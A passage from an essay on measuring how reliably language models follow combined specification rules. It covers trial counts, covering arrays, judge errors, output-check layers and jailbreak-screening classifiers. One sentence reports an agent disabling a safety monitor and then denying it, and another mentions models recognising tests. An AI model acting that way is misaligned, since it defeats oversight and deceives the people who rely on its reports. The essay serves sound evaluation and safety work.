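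Newer models don't improve on every rule. Claude Opus 5.5's failure rate on telling users that they are talking to an AI was 16.3 points higher than its predecessor's. Some parts of a specification may also have no public test. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives the example of GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's report on it discusses destructive changes to data but doesn't clearly evaluate whether the model pauses for approval when it should.

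### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a model passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean run is the upper limit with 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

A developer therefore needs 3,000 clean trials to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. Weaker claims need far fewer trials. Showing a joint rate of at least 95% with 99% confidence, as in the earlier example of painkiller questions, takes only 90 clean trials.

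Those trials have to be a random sample of the requests the claim covers. If a developer draws 3,000 requests from ordinary traffic and the model passes all of them, the overall failure rate is probably below 0.1%. But a model can have an overall rate that low and still always fail on one combination. Twenty requirements form 1,140 triples. If users asked for each triple equally often and the model failed every time on one of them, its overall failure rate would be 0.09%, still below 0.1%.

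To rule this out, the developer would have to test each triple separately, which takes 1,140 × 3,000 = 3.42 million clean trials. That gives 95% confidence in each triple's limit separately. For 95% confidence that all 1,140 limits hold together, each triple needs about 10,000 clean trials, or 11.4 million in total. These totals exclude sets of four or more.

A model can generate millions of answers fairly cheaply. Finding millions of different, realistic requests is harder, and so is grading the answers.

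### A shortcut from software testing

Software engineers have a similar problem with programs that have many settings. They often use a covering array, a small set of tests that includes every combination of any two settings, or any three. For three requirements that a user may or may not ask for, four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Concise | Cautious | Candid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | asked for | asked for | asked for |
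| 2 | asked for | – | – |
| 3 | – | asked for | – |
| 4 | – | – | asked for |

Any two columns contain all four possibilities: both, only the first, only the second and neither. Testing every combination of the three requirements would take eight tests. The saving grows quickly with the number of requirements. Twenty requirements have over a million combinations, but eight tests can cover every pair and 40 are enough to cover every triple.

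The method works for software because most faults involve few factors. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined fault records and found that one or two factors were enough to trigger 97% of the faults in medical devices, 76% in a web browser and 70% in a web server. Three were enough for 99%, 95% and 89% respectively, and no fault needed more than six.

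Language models may show the same pattern. In the company policy test, requests with three active rules failed about as often as requests with two (31.1% and 31.4%), which suggests that most of the failures already appear with just two rules.

A single test of a combination reveals much less about a language model than about a program. A program with a faulty pair of settings usually fails whenever the two occur together, so one test exposes the fault. If a model fails on a triple 5% of the time, one test would miss the problem 95% of the time. At that rate, it takes 59 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

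Repeating one request 59 times isn't enough, because failures also depend on the request, as the tests with several attempts showed. So each test in the array has to use many varied requests.

A standard 40-test array still cuts the total from 3.42 million trials to 24,000. Each triple occurs in five of the tests, so running each test with 600 different requests would give every triple its 3,000 trials. But nearly all of the tests would impose ten requirements at once, and one would impose all twenty. Models do much worse with that many requirements, so a failure might have nothing to do with the triple. A developer could limit each request to five requirements, but then even a perfect design would need at least 114 tests, because a set of five contains only ten triples.

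Covering arrays are therefore a good way to choose which combinations to try, and they will find triples that fail often. But they can't replace the thousands of trials needed to show that failures are rare.

### When the judge is wrong

This arithmetic assumes the developer can tell a failure from a success. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of requests, and a judge gives the wrong verdict on 2% of good answers and 2% of bad ones. The judge's verdicts on 100,000 answers would be as follows.

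| | Judge fails it | Judge passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad answers | 98 | 2 |
| 99,900 good answers | 1,998 | 97,902 |

The judge marks 2.096% of the model's answers as failures, compared with the 2.000% it would mark for a perfect model. In a test of 3,000 answers, that is 63 answers marked as failures instead of 60, and chance alone moves the count by about eight either way.

If the judge's error rate e were known exactly, the developer could correct for it:

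true failure rate = (reported failure rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

But a small error in the estimate of e ruins the correction. If e is 2.1% and the developer believes it is 2.0%, a perfect model appears to fail 0.1% of the time. To measure e to within 0.05 percentage points, the developer would need about 300,000 answers whose correct verdicts were already known.

An easier solution is for people to review every answer that the judge marks as a failure. In the test of 3,000 answers, they would read about 63 and find the roughly three real failures. This works as long as the judge seldom passes a bad answer. A judge that misses half of the bad answers doubles the number of trials needed, from 3,000 to 6,000. A judge can easily miss evasive answers, like the one about ibuprofen.

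A 2% error rate is also optimistic for judging compliance with a written policy. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several automatic evaluators with human labels of agents' work. On policy compliance, the evaluators' weighted agreement with the labels ranged from 0.595 to 0.672, below the 0.688 they would have scored by calling every case compliant. Giving the strongest evaluator the policy document lowered its score to 0.460. The human annotators agreed with each other in only 65–74% of cases, so some of the labels may be wrong.

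The wording of a rule can also mislead a judge. OpenAI's document at the time of SpecEval required models to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and a disclaimer. Ahmed and colleagues found that judges gave models failing grades for explaining how to perform CPR, even though it could have saved the person's life. Grading each answer five times, as Guo and Wolfe did, reduces random errors but not this kind, because the judge makes the same mistake each time.

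The company policy test avoids part of the problem. For each request, Liu, Hu and colleagues listed in advance what the answer had to include and avoid, so the judge didn't have to work out how the policies fitted together. This should make verdicts more consistent, although a mistake in the list would affect every model's grade.

### One layer among several

Some developers would say that critique conditioning doesn't need a failure rate of 0.1%, because it is only one layer of protection. A second program checks each answer before the user sees it, and if it rejects the answer, the model tries again or the request goes to a person. If the model fails on 1% of requests and the check catches 95% of the failures, only 0.05% of requests end in a bad answer. The two layers together meet the target, though neither would alone, and each is far easier to test than a single layer that has to be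 nearly perfect. On this view, a model that usually follows "concise, cautious and candid" is already valuable, since the check has less to reject.

Others would reply that the rare joint failures are the ones that matter. Developers find and fix common failures in testing. The remaining failures occur in unusual combinations, which may be new to the check too. If it catches only half of those failures, 0.5% of requests end in a bad answer, ten times the rate in the first calculation. Attackers can also search for rare failures, and an agent that acts for its user may do irreversible damage. An agent may even interfere with the check. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed such a case in October 2026, in which an agent took out a safety monitor and afterwards denied it.

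The disagreement is mainly about whether the check fails on the same requests as the model. A developer can measure this by collecting the model's failures on combinations held out of its training, having people confirm them, and counting how many the check catches. If it catches 95% of both these failures and ordinary ones, the first group's calculation holds. People also have to read some answers that passed the check, because failures the check misses would otherwise never be counted.

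How reliably an answer can be checked probably depends on the requirement. A program can count 50 words without error, and a simple classifier can probably detect a referral to a pharmacist. Checking for candour requires knowing which danger matters for the user, which takes much the same knowledge as writing the answer. A check built on a similar model is likely to miss the same dangers as the model that wrote the answer.

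### What output checks and training on principles add

The best-known evidence for output checks comes from attempts to extract dangerous information. In 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers that used rules written in plain language to screen both the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its answers. The success rate of 10,000 artificial attacks fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. But 4.4% is still 44 times the 0.1% target. The attacks were designed to succeed, so failures on ordinary requests would be far rarer. However, the classifiers looked for one broad kind of harm, which is easier than checking eleven demands on an answer.

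Some checks on agents can be exact. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* proposes turning each policy clause into a test that a program can apply to the record of an agent's actions, with the clauses that need interpretation kept separate. In an example from the Model Spec, an agent pays a user's bills automatically but has to ask before paying one whose bank details have changed. A payment system can compare the old and new details and block the transfer, whatever the model has decided. Adding other requirements can't weaken this check, because it doesn't depend on the model's attention.

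Training on principles is instead intended to improve the model's own decisions in cases that nobody listed. Anthropic argues that a model has to understand the reasons for a rule to apply it in new situations. A model that has learned that a warning is meant to protect the user might tell the person with failing kidneys to get help today, even though the written definition of "cautious" didn't cover the case.

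The evidence for this is encouraging but indirect. In 2024 OpenAI described deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall the relevant parts of its safety rules and reason about them before answering. Models trained this way resisted attacks better and also refused fewer harmless requests, so they improved on two competing demands at once. In OpenAI's March 2026 test, models that reason before answering usually complied more often than models of a similar release date that answer immediately.

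Reasoning doesn't help with every kind of rule, because a model can reason well about a principle that it has learned to give little weight. Huang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 between zero and 10,000 tokens to think, and its failure rate stayed between 30.8% and 31.6%. They conclude that the failures came from the model's social habits rather than its ability to work out an answer.

None of these experiments held out combinations of principles from training, so they don't show whether principles recombine better than critiques do. A developer could find out by training one model on critiques alone and another on the same critiques with reasons attached, such as "too long, because a worried reader will miss the warning". The developer would then test both models on the same held-out combinations.

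Monitoring after release can supply trials that laboratory tests can't. GovAI suggests it partly because models are getting better at recognising tests, which makes test results less trustworthy. Real traffic also contains combinations that test writers don't think of, though each may be very rare. If a service handles ten million requests a day and one in a million involves a particular triple, collecting 3,000 examples will take 300 days. Until then, the developer has to rely on the other layers for that triple, or have the model hand those requests to a person.
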